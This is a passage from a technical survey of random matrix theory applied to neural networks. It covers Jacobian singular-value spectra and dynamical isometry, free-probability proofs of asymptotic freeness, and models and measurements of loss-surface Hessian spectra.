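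Predicting the test error sometimes requires the correlation function as well as the response function. For random linear features, the error vector evolves under the product of two sample covariance matrices, WᵀW/N and XᵀX/n, and this product is not symmetric. A symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues has the same response function, but if the labels are noiseless, its error can only fall. With the product, the error can rise during training, and at N = n < d it grows like √t even without label noise. The correlation function captures this behavior. Its transform has two frequencies, which correspond to x and y in the two-variable resolvent of Bodin and Macris, who had left the comparison between the two methods as an open problem.

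The method also applies to SGD with fresh samples at every step. In this setting, smaller batches increase the variance but do not change the average path of the coefficients. A finite number of features leaves some error that further training cannot remove.

The method helps most when every layer is trained, because the matrices then change as the network learns. Bordelon and Pehlevan study deep linear networks, where training adds a low-rank part to each random weight matrix. The response then depends on both times, not only on the delay between them, and no single resolvent describes the dynamics. The equations for R and C still close in the proportional limit, and solving them numerically gives the training and test errors at all times. In nonlinear networks, a typical unit no longer follows a Gaussian process, and solving the equations generally requires random sampling.

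## Deep networks at initialization: Pennington's Jacobian spectra and Pastur's proofs

A deep network is easier to analyze before training, when its weights are random and its layers are independent of one another. Once training changes every layer, no fixed matrix governs the whole process. In 2017 Pennington and two co-authors calculated how strongly an untrained network stretches and shrinks the signals and gradients that pass through it. Their experiments suggest that this stretching and shrinking greatly affects how fast very deep networks learn.

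### The input-output Jacobian

Consider a network with L layers of N units each and an input x₀ with N entries. Layer l computes

hₗ = Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ and xₗ = f(hₗ),

where Wₗ is an N × N weight matrix and bₗ is a vector of biases. The input-output Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output x_L with respect to x₀. By the chain rule,

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes f′(hₗ) of the activation function.

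Training requires the gradient of the error with respect to every weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute it, multiplies the error vector e at the output by the transposes of the same matrices, one layer at a time, which gives Jᵀe at the input. If the singular values of J are tiny, the gradients in the early layers vanish and those layers hardly learn. If some are huge, the gradients explode and training is stable only with very small steps.

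The average squared singular value is easy to calculate in a wide network. Let the weights have variance σ_w²/N and the biases variance σ_b². The entries of hₗ are then approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance qₗ that follows the recurrence

qₗ = σ_w²E[f(√qₗ₋₁ g)²] + σ_b²,

where g is a standard normal variable. After a few layers qₗ usually settles near a fixed value q. The average squared singular value of a single factor DW is then

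χ = σ_w²E[f′(√q g)²],

and that of J is χ^L. In a network with 200 layers, χ^L is about 17,000 for χ = 1.05 and about 0.00004 for χ = 0.95. Initial weights therefore have to be "critical", with χ = 1.

For the ReLU, the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the network is critical when σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 0. The hard-tanh function equals h between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. Its slope is 1 for a fraction p of the units, so the network is critical when σ_w² = 1/p. Since p depends on q, the critical settings form a curve. As q shrinks, p approaches 1 and the curve ends at σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0, where the network is effectively linear.

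An average of 1 allows most singular values to be near zero and a few to be large. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all of them lie close to 1, so that every error vector roughly keeps its length during backpropagation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied it in 2013 in deep linear networks, whose learning dynamics they could solve exactly. In these networks, dynamical isometry holds with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, and the number of passes through the data needed for learning does not depend on depth, but neither is true with Gaussian weights.

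Replacing Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones had produced mixed results in nonlinear networks. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) explained why in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* by calculating the entire distribution of the Jacobian's singular values.

### Multiplying free matrices

The eigenvalues of a product depend on how the eigenvectors of the factors line up. Suppose that A and B are large symmetric matrices, each with half its eigenvalues equal to 0 and half equal to 2. If both are diagonal, with the zeros placed independently at random on each diagonal, a quarter of the eigenvalues of AB are 4 and the rest are 0, so the eigenvalues have mean 1 and variance 3. If we first randomly rotate B, so that its eigenvectors are unrelated to those of A, the variance is 2.

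Matrices in this kind of general position are asymptotically free. To define this, we take any polynomial in A and subtract a multiple of the identity so that its trace is zero, and we do the same for B. A and B are asymptotically free if the normalized trace of every product that alternates between such matrices from A and from B goes to zero as N grows. In this limit, the spectra of A and B determine every moment of the spectrum of AB. Dan Voiculescu invented free probability, the theory built on this condition.

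The practical tool is the S-transform. For a matrix with non-negative eigenvalues s, let

u = average of s/(z − s) = −1 − zm(z),

where m(z) is the Stieltjes transform. Inverting this relation gives z as a function of u, and the S-transform is

S(u) = (1 + u)/(u·z(u)).

If A and B are asymptotically free, the S-transform of AB is the product of the two S-transforms. For a matrix whose eigenvalues have average 1 and variance v, the S-transform begins S(u) = 1 − vu + …, so multiplying S-transforms adds the variances. In the example above, the variance is 1 + 1 = 2.

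To apply this to the Jacobian, Pennington and colleagues use the fact that a trace does not change when we move the first factor of a product to the end. JJᵀ therefore has the same moments as the product of W_LᵀD_L²W_L and J₋J₋ᵀ, where J₋ is the Jacobian of the first L − 1 layers. If these factors are free, repeating the step gives

S_JJᵀ = the product over all layers of S_Dₗ² · S_WₗWₗᵀ.

Each S-transform on the right is simple. For orthogonal weights it is 1/σ_w², and for Gaussian weights it is 1/(σ_w²(1 + u)). For the ReLU and hard-tanh, D² has eigenvalue 1 for a fraction p of the units and 0 for the others, and its S-transform is (1 + u)/(p + u). At the critical point the relation between z and u is then

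- zu = (1 + u)(1 + u/p)^L for Gaussian weights,
- zu = (1 + u)[(p + u)/(p(1 + u))]^L for orthogonal weights.

Solving for u at z just above the real axis gives m(z) = −(1 + u)/z. The imaginary part of m(z) then gives the density of the squared singular values. With one Gaussian layer and p = 1, the equation reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur equation for a square matrix. The predicted densities closely matched those of simulated networks of width 1,000.

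For a general activation function, the S-transform of D² has no simple formula. In *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) rearranged the equations so that the activation function enters only through the average of f′²/(z − f′²) over the Gaussian distribution of h. The resulting equation can have several solutions at each z. To find the correct one, they start with z far from the real axis, where the correct solution is known, and move z towards the axis in small steps, each time choosing the solution nearest the previous one.

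### Gaussian and orthogonal weights

Because variances add, the variance of the squared singular values of a critical network is

L(v_f + v_W).

Here v_f is the variance of f′² divided by the square of its mean. The weights contribute v_W = 0 if they are orthogonal and v_W = 1 if they are Gaussian, since the squared singular values of a square Gaussian matrix spread from 0 to 4. Because v_f cannot be negative, the variance for Gaussian weights is at least L for any activation function, so Gaussian weights cannot give dynamical isometry in a deep network.

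The table evaluates the formulas for critical networks with 200 layers. The average squared singular value is 1 in every row.

| Weights | Activation | Variance of squared singular values | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | linear | 200 | 23.3 |
| Gaussian | ReLU | 400 | 33.0 |
| Gaussian | hard-tanh, q = 0.1 | 200.3 | 23.4 |
| Orthogonal | linear | 0 | 1 |
| Orthogonal | ReLU | 200 | 23.3 |
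| Orthogonal | hard-tanh, q = 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

For Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value is about eL/p in a deep network. For orthogonal weights it is about eL(1 − p)/p once L(1 − p) is well above 1. (The 2017 paper sometimes says that the largest singular value itself grows linearly with depth. By its formulas the square does, so the singular value grows like √L.)

With the ReLU, p is always 1/2, so the spread grows with depth even if the weights are orthogonal. A ReLU network with orthogonal weights is about as badly conditioned as a linear network with Gaussian weights, which helps explain the mixed results with orthogonal weights. With hard-tanh, we can bring p as close to 1 as we like by choosing a smaller q. Pennington and colleagues estimate that dynamical isometry holds up to depth L if p is about 1 − 1/L.

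The isometry at that value of p is only approximate. In the table's last row, only 0.16 percent of each layer's units have zero slope, but over 200 layers they can affect up to 31 percent of all directions. The other 69 percent of the singular values are exactly σ_w^L = 1.17, because vectors in those directions pass only through units with slope 1. The affected 31 percent lie between 0 and 0.92. At q = 0.05 the affected share falls to about 0.2 percent.

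### Two universality classes

Pennington and colleagues (2018) take the depth to infinity while shrinking q just fast enough to keep the variance at a fixed value v. With orthogonal weights, the spectrum converges to a limit that depends only on v and the type of activation function.

For hard-tanh, let 1 − p = v/L. Each layer's factor in the S-transform is then close to 1 − (v/L)·u/(1 + u), and the product of the L factors tends to exp(−vu/(1 + u)). This is the Bernoulli class, named after the distribution of a slope that is either 0 or 1. For smooth functions such as the error function, the squared slopes are all close to their average, and only their variance matters in the limit. Each factor is then close to 1 − (v/L)u, and the product tends to exp(−vu), which is the limit for the smooth class.

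The two limits differ even when the variance is the same. For v = 0.25, solving the equations gives singular values between 0.57 and 1.56 in the smooth class. In the Bernoulli class, three quarters equal 1.13 and the rest lie between 0 and 0.82. A smooth activation function therefore shrinks no direction to zero, while a piecewise linear one scales most directions by the same factor and shrinks some nearly to zero.

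The required q also depends on the nonlinearity. For the error function, rescaled to have slope 1 at zero, v is about Lπ²q²/2 when q is small, so q has to shrink like 1/√L. For hard-tanh, 1 − p is exponentially small in 1/q, so q only has to shrink like 1/log L.

Related results exist for other architectures. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) extends the conclusions to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for image recognition, and applies them to networks with 10,000 layers. In these networks too, both the weights and the slopes have to be close to orthogonal. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and finds that all activation functions fall into a single universality class.

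### Training experiments

In 2017 Pennington and colleagues tested whether the shape of the spectrum matters for training. They trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, in batches of 1,000 images, and averaged the results over 30 random initializations. They compared three critical settings, tanh with σ_w² = 1.05, tanh with σ_w² = 2, and ReLU with σ_w² = 2. For each they tried Gaussian and orthogonal weights and four optimizers (variants of gradient descent), and tuned the learning rate separately.

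The theory predicts that orthogonal weights help considerably only in the first setting, where q is small, and the experimental results matched this prediction. With σ_w² = 1.05, orthogonal tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. In that setting, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights affected learning speed much more than the choice of optimizer.

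They then measured how many steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach 25 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 10 percent. At q = 0.025, the best learning rate shrank like 1/L and the number of steps grew like √L, whereas the learning time of orthogonal linear networks does not depend on depth.

The singular values stayed close together for some time after training began. A small positive q preserved the isometry for longer than the smallest values of q did, and it also gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy. Perfect isometry at initialization is therefore not the best starting point. The experiments used plain networks that are very hard to train at this depth, and they show a correlation between isometry and learning speed. The spectral formulas do not predict learning time.

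### The gap in the derivation

The product formula for the S-transforms requires Dₗ² to be asymptotically free from the weight matrices. Existing theorems guaranteed this for Gaussian or orthogonal weights and a diagonal matrix independent of them. In a network, however, the j-th diagonal entry of Dₗ is f′ evaluated at the j-th entry of Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ, so it depends on row j of Wₗ and, through xₗ₋₁, on all the earlier weights. Pastur pointed out that Pennington and colleagues' 2018 paper claimed freeness without addressing this dependence. Their 2017 paper also assumes freeness.

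Dependence of this kind could in principle change the spectrum of the product. If a diagonal matrix could depend on Wₗ arbitrarily, for example, we could set its j-th entry to zero whenever row j of Wₗ was unusually long. The dependence in a network is much weaker, because Dₗ depends on the N² entries of Wₗ only through the N entries of Wₗxₗ₋₁, which describe how Wₗ acts on a single direction.

### Pastur's proof for Gaussian weights

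Pastur considers one layer at a time. Let layer i have weight matrix W, biases b, input x and diagonal matrix D of activation derivatives, and let R = J₋ᵢJ₋ᵢᵀ, where J₋ᵢ is the Jacobian of the layers before it. The squared singular values of the Jacobian up to layer i are the eigenvalues of DWRWᵀD. R and x come from earlier layers, so they are independent of W and b. The only difficulty is D, which depends on W.

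The j-th entry of the vector h = Wx + b is Gaussian with variance q. The main step of the proof replaces each hⱼ inside f′ by √q·gⱼ, where the gⱼ are new independent standard normal variables that have nothing to do with W. Pastur connects the two cases continuously through

hⱼ(t) = √t·hⱼ + √(1 − t)·√q·gⱼ,

which has variance q for every t between 0 and 1. At t = 1 this is the real network, and at t = 0 the diagonal matrix is independent of the weights.

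He then differentiates the Stieltjes transform with respect to t. The derivative contains averages of a Gaussian variable times a function of it, and the identity E[g·F(g)] = E[F′(g)] turns these into averages of derivatives. The terms that come from hⱼ and gⱼ inside f′ cancel exactly, because the variance does not change with t. The remaining terms come from the weights outside f′, and their total is of order 1/√N. The Stieltjes transforms at t = 0 and t = 1 therefore have the same limit, and so do the spectra.

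With D independent of W, the standard theory applies. Let k(z) and δ(z) solve

δ = ∫ s/(ks − z) dμ_R(s) and k = ∫ s/(1 + δs) dμ_D²(s),

where μ_R and μ_D² are the limiting spectra of R and D². The Stieltjes transform of the layer's output spectrum is then ∫ 1/(ks − z) dμ_R(s). If every slope is 1, k equals 1/(1 + δ), and these are the equations for a sample covariance matrix with correlated inputs. Pastur shows that they are equivalent to multiplying S-transforms, which is Pennington's formula.

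The interpolation argument needs a bounded second derivative of f and a bounded matrix R. Pastur removes the first requirement by smoothing f slightly and letting the smoothing go to zero. He removes the second by capping the largest eigenvalues of R, which changes only a small fraction of the spectrum.

Pastur extends the theorem from layer to layer by induction. Once it holds for the first l layers, their Jacobian gives the matrix R for layer l + 1, whose weights are independent of the earlier ones. Pastur then only has to check that, with probability 1, the average squared eigenvalue of R stays bounded and q converges. The eigenvalue bound follows from the bounds on f′ and on the largest singular value of a Gaussian weight matrix, and the convergence of q follows from a law of large numbers for the outputs of each layer.

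This also strengthens the original claim. Pennington's formula concerned the spectrum averaged over many random networks. Pastur proved that the fluctuations vanish so fast that, with probability 1, the spectrum of a single network converges to the same limit as its width grows. (His theorem prints the recurrence for q without the term σ_b², which belongs there.)

### Three theorems for three kinds of weights

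Pastur's three papers treat a fixed number of layers L in the limit of infinite width. They set the weight scale σ_w to 1, which loses no generality because σ_w can be absorbed into f. They require the biases to have positive variance, and their main theorems also require f and f′ to be bounded.

| Paper | Weights | Condition on f, besides bounded f and f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Pastur (2020) | independent Gaussian entries | piecewise differentiable |
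| Pastur and Slavin | independent, identically distributed entries with mean 0 and finite fourth moment | continuously differentiable |
| Pastur (2022) | uniformly random orthogonal matrices | piecewise differentiable f′ |

The ReLU fails the boundedness condition. It also fails the condition on the biases, because a ReLU network is critical only if σ_b = 0. The second theorem also excludes hard-tanh, because its slope is discontinuous. Pastur and Slavin remark that f and f′ can grow polynomially if the weights and biases have enough finite moments, and that the required number of moments may increase with L.

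They first tried to extend the Gaussian result by interpolating between Gaussian and general weights, but found the proof long and tedious. Instead they remove one unit at a time, much as in the derivation of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The matrix WᵀD²W is a sum over units of Dⱼⱼ²wⱼwⱼᵀ, where wⱼ is row j of W. The slope Dⱼⱼ depends on wⱼ, but removing unit j removes both. This leaves a quadratic form in wⱼ, which concentrates around a fixed value. Because the form is nearly constant, its correlation with Dⱼⱼ is negligible, so the dependence has no effect in the limit.

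The spectrum depends on the distribution of the weights only through their variance, which is another case of universality. The distribution of the biases can matter, because b enters f′ directly and does not average out.

Pastur and Slavin also simulated two-layer networks of width 1,000. The spectra for several activation functions, including the linear one, were almost indistinguishable on a logarithmic scale, with differences of about 2 percent at the points they checked. At a fixed setting with Gaussian weights, however, the spectrum changes greatly with depth. As the depth L grows, nearly all the squared singular values approach zero, while a vanishing fraction of large ones keeps the average at 1 in a critical network. Weights drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which the theorem does not cover because its variance is infinite, produced very different spectra with power-law tails.

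The orthogonal case matters most for applications, because only orthogonal weights can give dynamical isometry. The entries of an orthogonal matrix are not independent, so neither of the earlier proofs applies. Pastur (2022), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of Large Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, uses the fact that a uniformly random orthogonal matrix has the same distribution after any fixed rotation. He rotates the coordinates so that the input x points along the last axis, then writes the weight matrix as a product of two independent factors. One determines how the matrix acts on the last axis, and hence all the slopes in D. The other is a random rotation of the remaining N − 1 dimensions. Dropping the last row and column changes the fraction of eigenvalues in any interval by at most a constant divided by N. In the remaining problem, the random rotation is independent of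 D, so known theorems solve it.

### Other proofs of freeness

A year earlier, *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (Collins and Hayase, 2021) had proved the orthogonal case with a similar idea. Let U be a rotation that leaves the input xₗ₋₁ of layer l unchanged. Replacing Wₗ by WₗU does not change Wₗxₗ₋₁, so it does not change Dₗ or anything later in the forward pass. Since Wₗ is uniformly random, WₗU has the same distribution as Wₗ. The spectrum of the Jacobian therefore has the same distribution with or without U, and we can choose U at random, independently of every slope in the network. U acts on every dimension except the direction of xₗ₋₁, which is negligible in the limit.

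Collins and Hayase assume that f′ is bounded, along with mild regularity conditions, but f itself can grow, so their theorem covers the ReLU. They set the biases to zero for simplicity, whereas critical tanh and hard-tanh networks with q > 0 have biases. Strictly speaking, the two theorems therefore cover different cases. Pastur's applies to the orthogonal tanh networks in Pennington's experiments, and Collins and Hayase's applies to critical ReLU networks.

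They also prove a stronger form of freeness, in which all the weight matrices and the whole collection of slope matrices are free from one another. This result assumes that the slope matrices have a joint limiting distribution, which the product formula for the Jacobian does not require.

Collins and Hayase credit Hanin and Nica with an earlier proof for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights. That proof replaces each unit's slope with a coin flip independent of the weights. This works in a single layer without biases because reversing the sign of a unit's weights wⱼ switches its slope between 0 and 1 but leaves wⱼwⱼᵀ unchanged, so the slope is exactly independent of wⱼwⱼᵀ.

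Yang's *Tensor Programs III* (2020) treats Gaussian weights more generally. It covers any computation built from multiplications by random matrices and their transposes and functions applied entry by entry. Its Free Independence Principle states that the diagonal matrices such a computation produces from Gaussian weights are asymptotically free from those weights. The principle allows activation functions that are not smooth, and the Jacobian formula follows from it. Pastur's results for Gaussian weights are narrower, but his method also gives explicit error estimates for each layer, and its extension with Slavin does not need Gaussian weights.

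### Limits of the theorems

Like the Marchenko–Pastur law, these theorems describe only the bulk of the spectrum and do not locate the largest or smallest singular value. In a network of width 1,000, a single singular value of 100 would barely change the distribution of singular values, but it would make gradients explode in one direction. The largest singular values in the table are edges of the limiting density, and showing that no singular value lies beyond them requires a separate proof.

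The theorems also stop applying once training begins. They rely on each layer bringing new randomness, but the updates make the weights of different layers depend on one another and on the data. The evidence that isometry persists early in training is experimental.

Finally, the depth has to stay fixed while the width N goes to infinity, but the networks in Pennington's experiments were half as deep as they were wide. In a linear network with Gaussian weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of a vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about 2L/N, compared with 5L/N for a critical ReLU network.

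With L = 200 and N = 400, the ReLU value is 2.5, so the squared length of a gradient typically varies by a factor of about five from one random initialization to another. In the limiting theory, this variation is zero. It is also zero in an orthogonal linear network of any depth, because each layer preserves lengths exactly. Orthogonal tanh networks with small q are nearly linear, so their gradient lengths should vary much less than those of ReLU networks. The theory is therefore probably most reliable for the networks that Pennington recommends.

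## The curvature of the loss surface

How fast a network learns depends on the gradients that reach each layer and on the curvature of the loss, the training error as a function of all p weights. In linear regression the curvature is constant, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives its spectrum for uncorrelated inputs, but in a neural network the curvature changes with the weights. In 2017 and 2018, Pennington and two co-authors tried to predict the spectrum for neural networks.

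### What the Hessian tells an optimizer

The residual on sample i, rᵢ = h(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, is the network's output minus the label. The loss is L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ². Its Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights.

Suppose gradient descent takes steps of size α near a minimum. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector of the Hessian H by 1 − αs, where s is the eigenvalue. The distance grows if s is above 2/α, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and the small eigenvalues then determine how long training takes. With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.1, for example, α has to stay below 0.02, and the distance along the flatter direction shrinks by less than 0.2 percent per step.

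A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian means that the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive. If some are negative and others positive, it is a saddle, and the optimizer can still reduce the loss.

### A Wishart matrix plus a Wigner matrix

Differentiating the loss twice splits the Hessian into H = H₀ + H₁, where

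- H₀ = (1/n) Σ ∇h(xᵢ)∇h(xᵢ)ᵀ,
- H₁ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²h(xᵢ).

The Hessian H of the loss is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix H₀ and a second matrix, H₁. H₀ has no negative eigenvalues, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the neural tangent kernel matrix divided by n, the number of training examples. H₁ shrinks as the residuals do, and any negative eigenvalues of H come from it.

*Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Pennington and Bahri, 2017) replaces both parts of the Hessian, H₀ and H₁, with standard random matrices. If all the derivatives in ∇h were independent Gaussians, H₀ would be a Wishart matrix, the sample covariance matrix of Gaussian data, and would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with γ = p/n. H₁ is a sum of many symmetric matrices with weights of either sign, so the paper treats it as a Wigner matrix, which has independent entries and a semicircular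 spectrum. The variance of its eigenvalues is 2E, where the energy E is the value of the loss.

They also assumed that H₀ and H₁ are asymptotically free, although both depend on the same weights and data. The spectrum of a sum of free matrices is easiest to find by writing z as a function of the Stieltjes transform m:

z = −1/m + 1/(1 + γm) − 2Em.

The second term comes from the Wishart matrix and the third from the Wigner matrix. Without the third, this is the Marchenko–Pastur equation rearranged.

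At E = 0 no eigenvalue is negative. As E grows, the Wigner matrix spreads the eigenvalues out, and the lower edge of the spectrum reaches zero at the critical energy

E_c = [1 − 20γ − 8γ² + (1 + 8γ)^(3/2)]/16.

Below E_c, every critical point in the model is a local minimum. Just above E_c, the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum lies below zero by a distance proportional to E − E_c. The eigenvalue density near the edge grows like the square root of the distance from it, so integrating the density from the edge to zero gives a share of negative eigenvalues proportional to (E − E_c)^(3/2).

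| γ = p/n | Critical energy | Negative eigenvalues at E = 0.125 | ½(1 − γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 7.6% | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 13% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.0013 | 17% | 0.031 |

At a fixed energy, more parameters per sample mean more negative eigenvalues, because H₀ then has more eigenvalues close to zero.

In Pennington and Bahri's simulations, critical points with few negative eigenvalues followed the 3/2 law. This is weak evidence for the Wishart and Wigner assumptions, because any spectrum with a square-root edge that moves steadily past zero gives the same exponent. The critical energy is a stricter test. In a memorization task, they found that the energy of the minima was close to ½(1 − γ)², the last column of the table, and they left the explanation as an open problem. At γ = 0.5, this energy is about eleven times the critical energy, and the simple model predicts that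 13 percent of the eigenvalues are negative at these minima, which have none. Part of the mismatch may come from the model's units, which fix the relative size of the first and second derivatives by assumption.

### The Fisher information matrix

*The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network* (Pennington and Worah, 2018) calculates the spectrum of H₀ without assuming that its entries are independent. For squared error, H₀ equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change. The network computes W₂f(W₁x), with N inputs, N hidden units and N outputs. The weights are Gaussian with variance 1/N, and H₀ is an average over unlimited Gaussian data.

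The activation function again matters only through a few constants: η and ζ, as for the spectrum of a random layer, and η′, the average of f′(z)². The theorem gives the Stieltjes transform as a double integral, which has a simple interpretation. Draw t₁ and t₂ independently from the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio 1, so that both lie between 0 and 4. The spectrum of H₀ is the distribution of the eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows

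- (η′ − ζ + ζt₁, ζ√(t₁t₂)),
- (ζ√(t₁t₂), η − ζ + ζt₂).

The top row belongs to the first-layer weights and the bottom row to the output weights.

For a linear network with η = η′ = ζ = 1, the two eigenvalues are 0 and t₁ + t₂. Half of the spectrum is zero because multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse doesn't change the network's output. For any nonlinear activation, the smallest eigenvalue is η − ζ, which is positive.

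| Activation, scaled so that η = 1 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Average of s² ÷ (average of s)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| error function | 0.086 | 7.51 | 2.36 |
| centred ReLU | 0.267 | 6.38 | 1.74 |
| (z + √6(z² − 1))/√13 | 0.923 | 2.25 | 1.11 |

The last column would be 1 if all the eigenvalues were equal. Pennington and Worah show that the linear network has the worst value and the quadratic function in the last row has the best, but they warn that this function may grow too fast for real networks.

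To connect the ratio to gradient descent, they started a network of width 128 at the weights of a "teacher" network, added noise of standard deviation 0.001 to the teacher's outputs, and measured how much one step of the best size could lower the loss. Across two families of activation functions, the decrease closely tracked the ratio. The noise produces a random gradient whose average squared length is proportional to the trace of H₀, and the curvature along that gradient depends on the trace of H₀². The best step should therefore lower the loss by about 0.0164 divided by the ratio. For the leaky ReLUs they plotted, this predicts a decrease of 0.013 to 0.014, and they measured 0.012 to 0.013. The experiment confirms the spectrum, but it covers only one step from nearly optimal weights, so it does not show whether a better ratio speeds up a full training run.

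### Measured Hessians

A network with 15 million weights has a Hessian with more than 200 trillion entries, too many to store. Researchers use the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the density of the spectrum from products of the Hessian with a few vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients.

Measurements of the Hessian's eigenvalues look much the same across architectures and datasets. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a large bulk near zero and a few isolated outliers, roughly one for each class the network distinguishes.

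Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, tested the random matrix models directly on two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The Hessians had a sharp peak at zero, a lopsided bulk, and outliers on both sides, none of which a semicircle has. For VGG-16, Granziol also measured the two parts separately:

- With more parameters than samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts a gap between the zero eigenvalues and the rest. The measured Gauss–Newton matrix had no gap, and most of its remaining eigenvalues crowded around zero.
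- The other part, H₁, had a sharp peak near zero and a few outliers instead of a semicircle.

Finite size cannot explain this, because the known error bounds for p parameters shrink like p^(−1/4), which is under 2 percent for 15 million parameters. Granziol concluded that the predictions of Pennington and Bahri probably do not hold for real networks, since they rely on the exact form of both spectra.

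An influential 2015 paper by Choromanska and co-authors modelled the whole Hessian as a Gaussian Wigner matrix and concluded that all local minima of a large network have nearly the same loss. The proof requires the extreme eigenvalues to stay at the edge of the semicircle with overwhelming probability, and Granziol showed that it fails once the matrix has outliers.

Granziol proposed two replacements, products of several random matrices and matrices with most entries set to zero. Their spectra peak at zero and look much more like the measured ones, but the evidence for them is this visual match. The product formula that Granziol fitted to H₁ describes complex eigenvalues spread over a disc, whereas H₁ is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. Sparsity does not fully explain the measured spectra either, since only about 8 percent of the entries sampled from VGG-16's Hessian were zero to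 hardware precision.

Researchers have now measured the Hessian spectra of large language models, but only coarsely. *HessFormer* (2025) covers a 70-billion-parameter model, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) covers OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Both use about ten Lanczos steps, so they approximate the whole spectrum with about ten points per starting vector. That is enough to find the large negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev report, but not to determine the shape of the bulk.

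Granziol and Juarev also show that measurement error can make a Hessian's spectrum look like that of a random matrix. They estimate each Hessian-vector product from the gradients at two nearby points. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, clear outliers appeared when the spacing parameter was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

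### An explanation from symmetry

Arjevani argues that randomness is the wrong starting point, because the bulk and the outliers appear even in very small networks, where limits of infinite size cannot explain them. The bulk also remains when there are far more samples than parameters, so a shortage of data cannot explain it.

Arjevani's alternative starts from a nearby, highly symmetric version of the problem, obtained by slightly changing the architecture or the data. The symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly equal, including many zeros. Returning to the original problem breaks the symmetry and spreads each group of equal eigenvalues into a cluster. For data drawn from k Gaussian clouds, one per class, an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 outliers, which explains the link between outliers and classes. The detailed analysis covers three-layer ReLU networks on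 simple data. Arjevani has so far only sketched the analysis for convolutional networks and transformers.

### Local statistics

Granziol co-wrote a partial defence of random matrix theory a year after criticizing it. In *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021) pointed out that Wigner's application to heavy nuclei had the same problem. The energy levels do not follow a semicircle, but the gaps between neighbouring levels match those of a random matrix.

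To compare gaps, we first rescale the eigenvalues so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, which removes the overall density. If the eigenvalues were independent points, a gap of size u would have density e^(−u), and 9.5 percent of gaps would be smaller than 0.1. For a random symmetric matrix the density is very nearly the Wigner surmise,

(πu/2)e^(−πu²/4),

and only 0.8 percent of gaps are that small. Eigenvalues of such matrices repel each other. The 2 × 2 case shows why: a matrix with rows (a, c) and (c, b) has a gap of √((a − b)² + 4c²), which is zero only if a = b and c = 0 both hold.

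Baskerville and colleagues computed every eigenvalue of Hessians with up to 20,060 rows. Their models included logistic regression and small networks on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a regression on bicycle-rental data with 13 inputs. The eigenvalue densities were far from semicircular, but the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues followed the Wigner surmise closely, both before and after training. They had to discard eigenvalues that were zero to within machine precision, which made up 29 to 40 percent of the total in the largest network. They could not test large networks, because the Lanczos algorithm used for large Hessians does not resolve individual gaps.

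This result does not support the predictions of Pennington and Bahri. The distribution of gaps between eigenvalues is the same for a very wide class of symmetric matrices, so it can't be used to identify which of them describes a network. The share of negative eigenvalues and the largest stable step size both depend on features of the spectrum that rescaling removes.

Local randomness does have one consequence for optimization. Training computes the Hessian's effect from a batch of b samples, so the batch Hessian is the true Hessian plus sampling noise. If the noise is a Wigner matrix whose eigenvalues have variance v/b, an isolated true eigenvalue θ well outside the noise appears at about

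θ + v/(bθ).

Small batches make the sharpest directions of the loss surface look sharper than they are. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, derived a formula for this effect that allows almost any noise spectrum. The formula requires the eigenvectors of the noise to be spread evenly over all coordinates, a property that usually accompanies universal gaps between eigenvalues. The researchers assume, but do not prove, that networks have this property.

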